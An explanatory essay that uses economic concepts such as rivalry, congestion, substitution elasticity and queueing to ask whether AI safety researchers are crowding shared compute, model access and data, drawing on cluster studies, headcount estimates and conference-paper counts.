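# Crowding of compute, model access and data in AI safety research

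## What does it mean for researchers to crowd a shared input?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals nobody intended. Much of this research is experimental. Researchers run AI models, alter them and measure what changes, which requires computing time, access to the models, and data. Many researchers share the same limited stock of some of these inputs, so when their number grows faster than the stock, each has less to work with. Economists long ago studied the same problem in farming, fishing and road traffic, and most of their terms apply here.

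A university computing cluster is one example of a shared input. Its main component is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that suits AI work because it does many small calculations at once. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored a research cluster of 319 Nvidia A100 GPUs over ten days in autumn 2024, when 150 people from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs. Use is usually measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU. The figure means little unless the chip is named, since a newer model does more in an hour. Running day and night for ten days, 319 GPUs supply 76,560 GPU-hours, or about 510 per user. If the number of users doubled to 300 and nobody bought more machines, the average share would fall to about 255 GPU-hours.

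Users would notice the queue before they noticed the average. Even with 150 users, the median wait was nearly two hours for jobs requiring one GPU and two days for jobs requiring several. Waits can also grow faster than the number of users. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) derives, for a simplified queue, waiting times that scale as 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the load, the fraction of capacity in use. If doubling the users raises the load from 45% to 90%, that factor rises from 1.8 to 10. At a load of 100% or more, the queue keeps growing until people give up or an administrator starts rationing.

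Over those ten days, however, the cluster used only 29% of its computing capacity. The scheduling software gave each job exclusive use of its GPUs, and half of the jobs kept less than 5% of the chip's processing units busy on average. Users also gave the scheduler poor estimates of how long their jobs would run. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a second university cluster, with 219 GPUs and fixed monthly quotas for 12 groups of users, where jobs queued because of the quotas while average utilization was 19.8%. So a long queue does not prove that there are too few machines. Users on such clusters compete for reservations, and a reserved GPU is unavailable to others even when it is idle. This is still crowding, but better scheduling could relieve part of it without adding GPUs.

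### Some computing vocabulary

A current AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that applies them to an input. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against a large body of data. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that changes how a finished model behaves.

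Fine-tuning can require little compute. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) reports using a single GPU to fine-tune models to extract findings from radiology reports. The method stores the model's weights at low precision and trains only a small set of added parameters. The study estimates that the work would fit on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card, though it did not log peak memory use.

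Most people reach the strongest models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model on a company's servers and receive the replies. The company keeps the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run or modify them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires an open-weight model to come with complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The paper calls a model closed if it takes in text and returns text but hides the processing. Access can also fall between these two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the field by a large group of experts, lists companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an API without releasing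 the weights. It also warns against equating open weights with open source, because developers who publish weights usually withhold the training code and data.

A single safety study often uses both GPU time and API access. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests whether models refuse unsafe requests while using software tools. It used about 90 A100 GPU-hours for the open-weight models and about 200,000 API calls overall.

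### Rival and excludable inputs

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1989) gives the standard definitions of rivalry and excludability. A good is purely rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and purely non-rival if one person's use does not limit another's at all. It is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the law. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019) gives a machine and an hour of a doctor's time as examples of rival goods, and calculus as a non-rival one, because any number of people can use it at once.

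Few real inputs are purely rival or purely non-rival. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free online textbook, treats rivalry as a matter of degree. For example, a quiet road is non-rival but becomes rival at rush hour. Below, "rival" means that one person's use leaves less for others, even if some remains.

| Input | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | Yes. On most shared clusters a GPU serves one job at a time. | Yes, by whoever runs the machines. |
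| Model weights | No. Another copy costs almost nothing. | Yes, while the developer keeps them private; hardly at all after release. |
| Query capacity (requests to an API) | Partly. Requests from all customers run on the same servers. | Yes. The provider sets prices and limits and can refuse a customer. |
| Expert labelling time (specialists judging or annotating examples) | Yes. An hour spent on one project is gone for the rest. | Yes. |
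| Datasets | No, as files, though exposure can spoil some test sets. | Yes, until somebody publishes them. |

Romer saw no interesting sense in which a good could be rival and yet non-excludable, but CORE Econ gives ocean fish as an example. The disagreement matters a little here because a university can easily shut strangers out of its cluster, while every member of the university may have a right to submit jobs. CORE Econ calls this kind of good a common-pool resource, meaning a rival good from which outsiders can be excluded but insiders cannot.

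Query capacity is the hardest entry to classify, because researchers outside a provider usually cannot tell why it limits requests. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a test of how well language models reason about dates and clock times, notes that its API runs were subject to "provider-specific request limits and operational budgets". A request limit may reflect full servers, but it may equally be a commercial or security policy that would stay in place even if half the servers were idle.

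People who complain of scarcity in safety research may mean that other users have taken the input, that its owner is withholding it, or that it costs too much. If all but one safety researcher vanished overnight, the one who remained would have all the GPUs on a cluster reserved for safety work. But the private weights of a company's best model would still be private, and the price of renting a GPU from a commercial cloud would probably not move much, since safety researchers are a small part of that market. Of these three inputs, safety researchers crowd only the cluster.

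Researchers from other fields can also crowd a shared input. On the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues monitored, researchers in chemistry and in chemical and biological engineering together reserved 61% of the GPU time, while those in computer science reserved 4.9%. A safety researcher there could get much less GPU time from one year to the next even if the number of safety researchers stayed the same.

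The remedies differ too. CORE Econ calls a non-rival good artificially scarce when its owner bars people from using it. Excluding them hurts them without helping other users, though the owner may still have good reasons, such as fear of misuse. For a crowded good, keeping some people out can raise the total benefit. The textbook's example is a public swimming pool that charges an entrance fee equal to the cost that one more swimmer imposes on the others.

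### Average product, marginal product and congestion

The average product of researchers is their total output divided by their number. The marginal product is what one more researcher adds to the total when everything else stays fixed. JoVE's *Marginal Product I* illustrates marginal product with a bakery that has a fixed number of ovens. The first extra workers raise output substantially because they keep the ovens busy, but later ones add less because they have to wait for an oven. In the farming example in CORE Econ's *Unit 1 Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits*, doubling the number of farmers on fixed land raises the total harvest but cuts grain per farmer from 630 to 486 kilograms. Similarly, a research field can achieve more every year while output per researcher falls.

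Congestion is the loss that each user of a rival input imposes on the others when supply does not keep up. If users shared the 319-GPU cluster equally, a 151st user would receive 507 GPU-hours over the ten days. All of those hours would come from the existing 150 users, who would lose about 3.4 each. How much research is lost depends on what they would have done with the hours. If they would have reserved them and left them idle, no research would be lost.

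The newcomer has little reason to count that loss. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces the classic statement of this point to H. Scott Gordon, a Canadian economist who surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in 1951. Catches, especially of lobster, had not risen in years, though the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. Gordon's explanation was that people deciding whether to take up fishing look at the average catch, which is what they can expect to bring home, and ignore that others would have caught part of it anyway. People keep joining until the average catch only just covers the cost of fishing, and by then the marginal catch, the amount one more fisherman adds to the total, is well below that cost.

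Research resembles a fishery only in part. Overfishing shrinks next year's stock, but heavy GPU use today doesn't reduce the GPU-hours available tomorrow. Many safety researchers also care about the field's total output, not only their own papers. Much of the entry into the field depends on funders, who could weigh a new group's marginal product if they knew it. But funders can make the same basic error, since a grant-maker who judges a new group by the papers it produces is measuring something close to the average product rather than the marginal one.

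As a field grows, groups also unknowingly repeat each other's projects and rush out weak work to be first. Congestion is a separate problem that occurs even when every project is different and worthwhile.

### Who does safety research, and with what

Safety researchers work in several kinds of institution, and which inputs are scarce for them depends heavily on which one.

Companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of the day), such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ safety staff. These staff run experiments on the company's GPUs and can study the weights of its models, often before release. They share the GPUs with colleagues who build and sell the company's products. An outside researcher is one who doesn't work for the developer of the model being studied, so an Anthropic employee is an outsider to OpenAI's models.

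Academics rely on university clusters, research grants and shared national facilities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The survey covered AI researchers in general, so it is only a rough guide to safety researchers. US academics can apply to two national programmes, ACCESS and the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. Access to national machines has been uneven, with universities in the top research tier accounting for about 71% of users and roughly three-quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023.

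Non-profit groups such as METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, and Redwood Research rely mostly on donations. They rent GPUs from cloud companies and pay for API calls, and a few have arrangements with developers for earlier or deeper access to models. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute have public money and can negotiate with companies to test models before release. Fellows are newcomers who spend some months on a training programme such as MATS under an experienced mentor. The programme typically provides a stipend and some computing budget, and a fellow's access to other resources may depend on where the mentor works.

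### When congestion matters

Adding researchers will lower output per person through congestion only if three conditions all hold. One is that the input is rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. Open weights are not rival, because a thousand newcomers can download them without leaving less for anyone else. But those newcomers will then want GPUs to run the weights on, so a release can shift crowding from model access to compute.

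Crowding also requires supply to grow more slowly than the number of users. If the 319-GPU cluster had doubled along with its users, each user would still have had 510 GPU-hours. Supply should include anything that gets more work out of each machine, such as faster chips, methods that need less compute, and schedulers that do not leave 71% of the capacity idle.

The last condition, that researchers cannot easily do without the input, varies most from project to project. The radiology models could move to a consumer graphics card if the cluster filled up. The tool-use study needed 90 GPU-hours, which would fit within one user's ten-day share even after the number of users had doubled. But the study also partly aimed to find out how particular closed models behave, so if their providers had cut the request limits, spare GPU time could not have replaced the API calls.

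## How does a fixed supply of inputs lower output per researcher?

When the number of researchers grows faster than the supply of compute, the loss in output per researcher depends on how well each researcher can work with less compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a lab that minimizes its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ percent. The two inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If they are complements, adding more of one has limited benefit without more of the other.

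### The production function

A production function is a formula for the output that given amounts of inputs can produce. The usual one for studying substitution keeps σ the same whatever the mix of inputs, and so has the name constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For compute K and researchers L it is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is research output, and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. Doubling both inputs doubles output.

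The formula is undefined at two values of σ, and a simpler one replaces it at each. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, so output depends entirely on whichever is scarcer. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas, and adding 1% more researchers always raises output by (1 − a) percent. When σ is above 1, researchers could produce something even with no compute.

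Suppose the two inputs have equal weight (a = 0.5), and a field with 100 researchers and 100 units of compute produces 100 units of output. The number of researchers then doubles while compute stays the same.

| σ | Output with 200 researchers | Output per researcher | Added by one more researcher | Most that any number could produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 200 |
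| 1 | 141 | 0.71 | 0.35 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 147 | 0.73 | 0.44 | no limit |

Output per researcher falls in every row, even the last (σ = 2.58, from an estimate discussed below), where the inputs replace each other easily, so a fall is weak evidence of a severe bottleneck. After one doubling, the rows for σ = 0.5 and σ = 2.58 differ by only 0.06 or 0.07 units per researcher, and nobody can measure research output that finely. The differences widen as the number of researchers grows. With 1,000 researchers and the same 100 units of compute, output per researcher in the four rows would be 0.10, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.46.

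The limit in the last column exists whenever σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5 the exponent r is −1, so the researchers' term in the formula is 0.5/L, which shrinks towards zero as L grows. That leaves only the compute term, 0.5/100, and its inverse, 200, is the limit on output. The first doubling of researchers adds 33 units of output, the second 27 and the third 18. At σ = 1 output has no limit, but with equal weights, doubling it takes four times as many researchers.

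The weight on compute can matter as much as σ. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated this weight for companies that build frontier models. They used the standard result that if a company buys its inputs in competitive markets and σ is 1, the weight equals compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's reported 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, a compute share of 59%. The share rose to about 75% when they counted only research staff and included staff equity and a broader set of research costs. They settled on 67%. With that weight and σ = 1, doubling the researchers in the example would raise output only to 126, or 0.63 per researcher, which is worse than the result for σ = 0.5 with equal weights. For people who mainly write proofs or policy papers, the weight on compute would be close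 to zero, so doubling their number could nearly double their output.

The formula also leaves out duplicated work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) accounts for this with a separate exponent that makes research effort count for less when many people work in parallel.

### Why too many researchers may enter

Paying for twice as many researchers to get 41% more output may still be worthwhile, depending on what the newcomers would otherwise have done. But newcomers, like Gordon's fishermen, decide whether to join based on the average product. At σ = 1, with 200 researchers sharing the compute equally, the average product is about 0.71 units, while one more researcher raises the field's total by only 0.35. The other 0.35 is offset by lower output from the existing 200, who each lose a little under 0.002 units and probably never notice.

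Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, turned his account of the fisheries into a formal model. As Parent and colleagues describe it, the model uses a few equations to relate the cost and revenue of fishing to fishing effort. In the example, suppose that each researcher could instead produce 0.5 units, measured in the same terms, in an uncrowded field. The best number of researchers is then 100, because the hundredth adds 0.5 units, as much as they would produce elsewhere. Output is 100 units, the researchers give up 50 units elsewhere, and the gain from having the compute is 50. If anyone may use the machines, however, people will keep arriving until average output falls to 0.5 units. That happens at 400 researchers, who produce 200 units and give up 200 elsewhere. The gain is then zero, even though the machines are busy and people are publishing.

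Economists call that gain rent. Gordon argued that most of what people call overexploitation of fisheries reflects the fact that "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent". He added that other common property has similar problems. According to Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), economists usually credit Gordon and a 1955 paper by Scott with the first statement of the conventional theory of the commons, although Garrett Hardin's much more famous 1968 essay, "The Tragedy of the Commons", mentions neither.

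The two accounts suggest different remedies. Hardin traced the problem to free will in a world of limited capacity, which led him to favour coercive rules. Karpoff (2021) criticises this view and prefers the earlier work on property rights by Gordon and others. For a computing cluster, the property-rights view focuses on the terms on which people get machine time. In the example with 200 researchers, one more unit of compute would add 0.71 units of output, and each researcher uses half a unit. If the cluster charged for compute at that rate, each researcher would pay 0.35 and keep 0.35, which is what one more researcher adds, so newcomers would have the right incentive. Researchers who rent GPUs from a commercial cloud already face a similar charge, since they pay a price that other customers are also willing to pay. Over-entry is mainly a risk where machine time is free to members.

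The example doesn't show whether AI safety has too many researchers. If researchers could produce only 0.1 units elsewhere, the best number would be 2,500 rather than 100, and a field of 400 would be much too small. People who think safety research is far more valuable than the alternatives will conclude that the field should grow even at a low marginal product, but they should still count that product correctly.

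### Waiting for a machine

The production function leaves out time lost in queues. The simplest queueing model, M/M/1, has one machine that takes jobs in the order they arrive. Jobs arrive at random times and have random lengths, with short jobs more common than long ones. The average time from submitting a job to getting the result is s/(1 − ρ), where s is the average length of a job and ρ is again the load. If the average job runs for six hours, a result takes 12 hours on average at 50% load (six waiting and six running), 60 hours at 90% and five days at 95%.

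The delay is inversely proportional to the machine's spare capacity. Raising the load from 90% to 95% adds only about a twentieth to the work done, but it halves the spare capacity and so doubles the delay. Raising the load from 50% to 55% adds just 0.2 times the length of a job to the delay.

Users who submit one more job also underestimate how much it delays others. In this model the average number of jobs waiting or running is ρ/(1 − ρ), so each extra job adds 1/(1 − ρ)² job-lengths to everyone's combined time. At 50% load that is four job-lengths, two of which are the submitting user's own time. At 90% load it is 100, of which ten are the user's own time and 90 are delays to people further back in the queue. This is the same gap between average and marginal as in the fishery, but it widens rapidly as the machine fills up.

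Real clusters have many GPUs, which shortens the wait for small jobs. When hundreds of GPUs serve one queue, one becomes free every few minutes, so a job that needs only one can start quickly even at high load. But a job that needs 64 at once has to wait until that many are free together. This fits the much longer waits for multi-GPU jobs on the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues monitored.

Waiting for compute also slows some researchers more than others. A researcher who has a paper to write while a job is queued may lose almost no time, but one who is debugging a training run must see each result before choosing the next experiment, and may get through only a couple of experiments in a week.

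### What AI companies' spending suggests about σ

Nobody has measured σ for safety research. The closest available estimate is for companies that build frontier models. Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more hardware. In their model, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on research effort, which is a CES function of research compute and labour. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research effort, however much human or AI labour a company adds.

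They couldn't observe research effort directly, so they inferred σ from what the companies bought. A company that minimises its costs will choose its compute per researcher according to

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant,

where w is the wage, p is the price of compute and ln is the natural logarithm. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a σ of 0.5 implies that the company will use about three times as much compute per researcher. A σ of 2.58 implies about 380 times as much.

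The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 firm-years (one company in one year each), 11 of them from DeepMind. Much of the data is approximate. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and do not separate researchers from other staff. Some wages come from financial statements and the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu priced compute using rental prices for the GPUs each company was probably using, adjusted for speed. Measured this way, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes.

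They then repeated the analysis, measuring the compute input as the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. An experiment close to the size of the best current model requires more compute each year, so a fixed amount of compute becomes less useful for some purposes. They calculated the number of experiments by dividing research compute by the compute used to train that year's models. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and near-frontier experiments work only in fixed proportions.

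Both results depend on wages making up a shrinking share of research costs. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. Buyers who spend a larger share of their budget on something as it gets cheaper must be using it in place of something else, so σ is above 1. But models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages did. Measured by that price, buyers spent a larger share on experiments even as they became more expensive, so they evidently found them hard to do without, and σ is below 1.

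It is hard to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu note that the first has better data. They also point out that if the first version described research correctly, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. I read this as a stronger reason to doubt the first version than to trust the second.

Research compute is the weakest part of the data because the companies do not publish it. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio were different but constant, the estimates of σ would be unaffected. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the second could be badly wrong. A constant ratio also means that every company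 could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so that input never varies in the data. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second regression appears to account for 98% of the variation.

The ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024. It seems to come from two reported figures, $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* that the meaning of this split is unclear. The group has separately estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. By that estimate, experiments, synthetic data and other research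 used about nine times as much compute as the final runs.

Whitfill and Wu also checked how much their results depended on their choices. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowered the first estimate to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe this last result as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 makes the inputs complements rather than substitutes. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check, but allowing for errors in the underlying data raised its standard error to 0.42, which makes it compatible with a σ of up to about 0.7. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, calls the findings inconclusive.

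### Arguments that compute limits research less than this

With so little data from AI research, people have borrowed values of σ from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. In the Forethought research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that with equal weights, fixed compute and a σ of about 0.7, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could make AI software improve only about six times faster than today. The economic estimates he had heard of range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which give limits of about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

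Davidson considers the lower limits implausible because researchers with unlimited time to think could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and optimise all their software. He thinks this would speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold, which would put σ between about 0.83 and 1. He bases this estimate on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could reply that the maximum speed is low.

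His other main argument is that there are several routes to better AI, so a shortage of compute stops progress only if it blocks all of them. If large experiments are too expensive, people can extrapolate from small ones or build better software around existing models. He connects this to the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis about why σ seems to be higher over long periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has nothing for many of them to do, but over the years its managers find methods that suit the larger workforce.

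Davidson also objects to counting compute at all, because researchers need experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same GPUs can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, only near-frontier experiments matter. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world had enough compute to run fell substantially over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives more weight to the opposing argument that some innovations depend on scale, so rapid software progress may be difficult without larger training runs. It describes this argument as suggestive and the evidence for it as shaky.

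Finally, Davidson gives reasons to distrust the borrowed numbers. They come from messy data in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, whereas the debate about automated research concerns increases of many thousandfold. They also cover only increases in the number of workers, while AI researchers might become cleverer and faster too. Even so, he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 10–40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, with no additional hardware.

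Some of these arguments are much less relevant to crowding among human researchers. The objection about extrapolation is much weaker for a field that only doubles or triples in size, because it stays close to the range that the economic data cover. People also reorganise their work more slowly than Davidson expects AI systems to, perhaps over years rather than weeks, so the lower short-run values of σ are more relevant to a field that is growing quickly. The arguments about smaller and more efficient experiments still apply, because a safety researcher with less compute can run such experiments too.

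Most of this disagreement makes little difference for a single doubling. Davidson's σ range of 0.83 to 1 gives an output per head of 0.70 to 0.71 in the worked example. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a σ of 0.61, which gives 0.68. Tadepalli took that σ from an economic model by Epoch AI and tested values from 0 to 0.83. In that paper, "compute" means the machines that run AI researchers and excludes experiments. Only a σ near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, would lower output per head much further, toward 0.50.

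### From company research to safety research

The value of σ might be different in safety research. Whitfill and Wu's model is about making algorithms more efficient, and the companies they studied test new algorithms by training models. Many safety projects instead examine a model that someone else has already trained. The compute they need depends on the size of that model and what the researchers do with it, so a tenfold increase in the size of frontier training runs does not increase the compute needed for an experiment on last year's open-weight model. For such work, counting raw compute seems more reasonable than counting near-frontier experiments. The latter may be more accurate for research on problems that appear only in the largest models, though outside researchers who study those problems may run short of model access before they run short of GPUs.

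Their method would also be difficult to apply outside companies, because it works only if the buyer can freely exchange researchers for compute at market prices. A university group with a fixed quota on a cluster and a grant that pays only for salaries can't give up a researcher to get more GPUs. Its compute per researcher reflects the rules of the cluster and the grant, so a regression on that ratio would reveal little about σ.

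A field can adapt to scarce compute in ways that a single project cannot. A project that needs 1,000 GPU-hours may be impossible with 500, which is a σ of zero. But if GPUs are scarce, newcomers can choose theory or experiments on small models, so σ will be higher for the field than for most of its projects. The production function combines all research into a single output, so total output could fall only slightly even if questions that require a lot of compute go unanswered.

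## Have safety researchers multiplied faster than their compute?

The number of people doing technical AI safety research roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and many more now publish on the subject without working for a safety organisation. No comparable total exists for the compute they can use. The closest evidence comes from one computing cluster reserved for safety work, where GPUs per user seem to have fallen by more than half. Most other figures show a widening gap between universities and companies, but a researcher can fall further behind the companies and still have more compute than before.

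### Counting researchers and papers

Headcounts of the AI safety field use full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. By this measure, the number of people working on technical safety research grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in September 2025, or 26% a year. The number working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical questions rose from about 100 to 500, but they need few GPUs.

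These numbers are rough. The person who compiled them searched for organisations that work on AI safety, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. The technical list for 2025 has 70 entries, ranging from the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, to people working alone. One group, Apart Research, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is listed with 10 FTEs, put the true figure at about 18. The researcher thought the larger problem was that the list left out many academics who work on safety outside organisations labelled as AI safety, as well as many Chinese groups.

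Even the growth rate is uncertain. A curve fitted to the 2022 data predicted 484 FTEs for 2025, well short of the 620 on the new list. Growth may have sped up, or the second search may have been more thorough.

Publication records suggest that the number of people left out far more than doubled, so omitting them probably distorts the growth rate. In 2026, a team used a language model to identify AI safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences.

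| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew more than 15-fold while the headcount doubled. The conferences grew about two and a half times, which explains a small part of the difference. Most of the rest seems to come from authors not included in the headcount. The team searched the full texts of papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Among the papers it could retrieve, it found links in five of nine from 2019 but only 150 of 954 from 2026. The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the conclusion.

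Even so, the table does not show a 15-fold increase in demand for GPUs. A model given only abstracts cannot distinguish a newcomer from an established researcher who has begun to describe the same work as safety. Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest safety topic in the early years of the data, and many people worked on it long before language models made safety a popular subject. Someone who moves into safety from another part of machine learning usually brings an existing share of a university cluster, while a graduate of a safety training programme who starts an independent project has no such share to bring.

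The papers do show that the growth is in work that needs compute. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 1,698 are on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), training methods for alignment, adversarial robustness or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 27 are on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, and 26 on policy. But conferences like these favour experiments, and theorists often publish elsewhere, so the field as a whole depends less on GPUs than its conference papers do.

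### A cluster for safety researchers only

In February 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, opened a cluster that gives safety researchers free computing time. By that November about 200 people had received access, for 63 projects, and the cluster had contributed to 32 papers, according to the center's newsletter (*AISN #28*, 2023). A later issue (*AISN #45*, 2024) reported totals since the launch of around 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from 2024.

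The Center for AI Safety's cluster had 256 A100 GPUs, in 32 machines of eight, according to its *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. By April 2025, the Center was not taking new applications, according to a notice on its form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. The form was mainly for professors "with our current limited capacity." Another notice from 2025 limited new outside access to people with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, though the Center still gave the cluster's size as 256 GPUs. Its website now lists 80 A100s and more than 150 active users.

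| Date | A100 GPUs | Users |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | probably 256 | about 200 given access since launch |
| December 2024 | probably 256 | about 350 since launch |
| 2025 | 256 | no figure |
| 2026 | 80 | more than 150 active |

The user figures measure different things, because the first two include people who had finished their projects and left, but they are enough to calculate a minimum fall in GPUs per active user. At most 200 people could have been active in November 2023, so if the cluster already had 256 GPUs then, it had at least 1.28 per active user. It now has at most 0.53, a fall of at least 58%. The chips are the same model, so GPU-hours from the two dates are comparable. With equal sharing, a user's portion over ten days would have gone from at least 307 GPU-hours to at most 128, about a quarter of what the general university cluster described earlier could supply to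 each of its users.

The cluster's 2023 size is the least certain figure, because the dated descriptions of it as having 256 GPUs are from 2025. Capacity per user would have held steady or risen only if the cluster had started with 107 GPUs or fewer.

GPUs per user fell in absolute terms, but new entrants did not cause the fall. The number of GPUs dropped by 69%, while the number of active users may have fallen or risen somewhat. The most likely reason for the cut is money, because the Center runs the cluster on Oracle's cloud and gives the computing time away, but that is a guess. Growth in the field would show up mainly in the people the Center turned away. Refusing new users protects the average share of existing users, and that average excludes researchers who have no access to the cluster.

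New researchers did reduce the average number of GPUs per researcher in the early period. WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage software, reports in *Meet Center for AI Safety* that the number of researchers grew sixfold in 18 months to more than 200. That implies a start of about 35, or some seven GPUs each if all 256 were already running. The fall to about 1.3 GPUs each probably did little harm, since a new cluster with 35 users is likely to have had machines to spare. The number of papers also rose, from 32 in the first ten months or so to 77 in 2024. Part of that increase is the first year's work reaching print, since papers appear months after the experiments, but it shows little sign of serious congestion.

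WEKA says some of the capacity was also wasted because GPUs sat idle when the old storage system could not supply data fast enough. The company is advertising its own product and doesn't report how busy the GPUs were before or after the system was replaced. Still, its account fits the idle capacity that Sheinberg and colleagues measured on their university's cluster.

### How the cluster rations its time

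The cluster's rules show where its managers expected crowding. Grant holders with full project access have no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours, and each project leader can initially add up to four collaborators. People on training programmes and other early-career researchers typically get access to only part of the cluster. Jobs normally stop after 48 hours, and the scheduler gives lower priority to those that need many GPUs. The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* warns that in the weeks before conference deadlines it may be "difficult or impossible" to reserve GPUs in advance, and that the scheduler alone may decide whose jobs run first.

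An annual average understates the effect of those deadlines. Safety researchers submit to the same few conferences, so they want the machines in the same weeks, and waiting times rise steeply as a cluster approaches full load. A cluster that is half empty in March can be badly congested in May. The Center reviews projects three times a year, just after the main deadlines, when the demand has already passed.

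Priority in the queue also depends on how much a group has used the cluster compared with other groups. The Center for AI Safety tells users that a group requesting more GPUs than a job needs will lose priority faster and wait longer next time. The longer wait partly serves the same purpose as the charge for compute in the fishery example, because it discourages waste among people who already have access. But it doesn't raise money for more machines, which a charge in dollars could do.

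### A widening gap with industry

Universities once built many of the largest AI models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and identified those in the top quarter for training compute for their time. Academic labs produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams produced 81%. The largest language-model-style system from an academic-led team, a model of protein sequences, was trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industry model.

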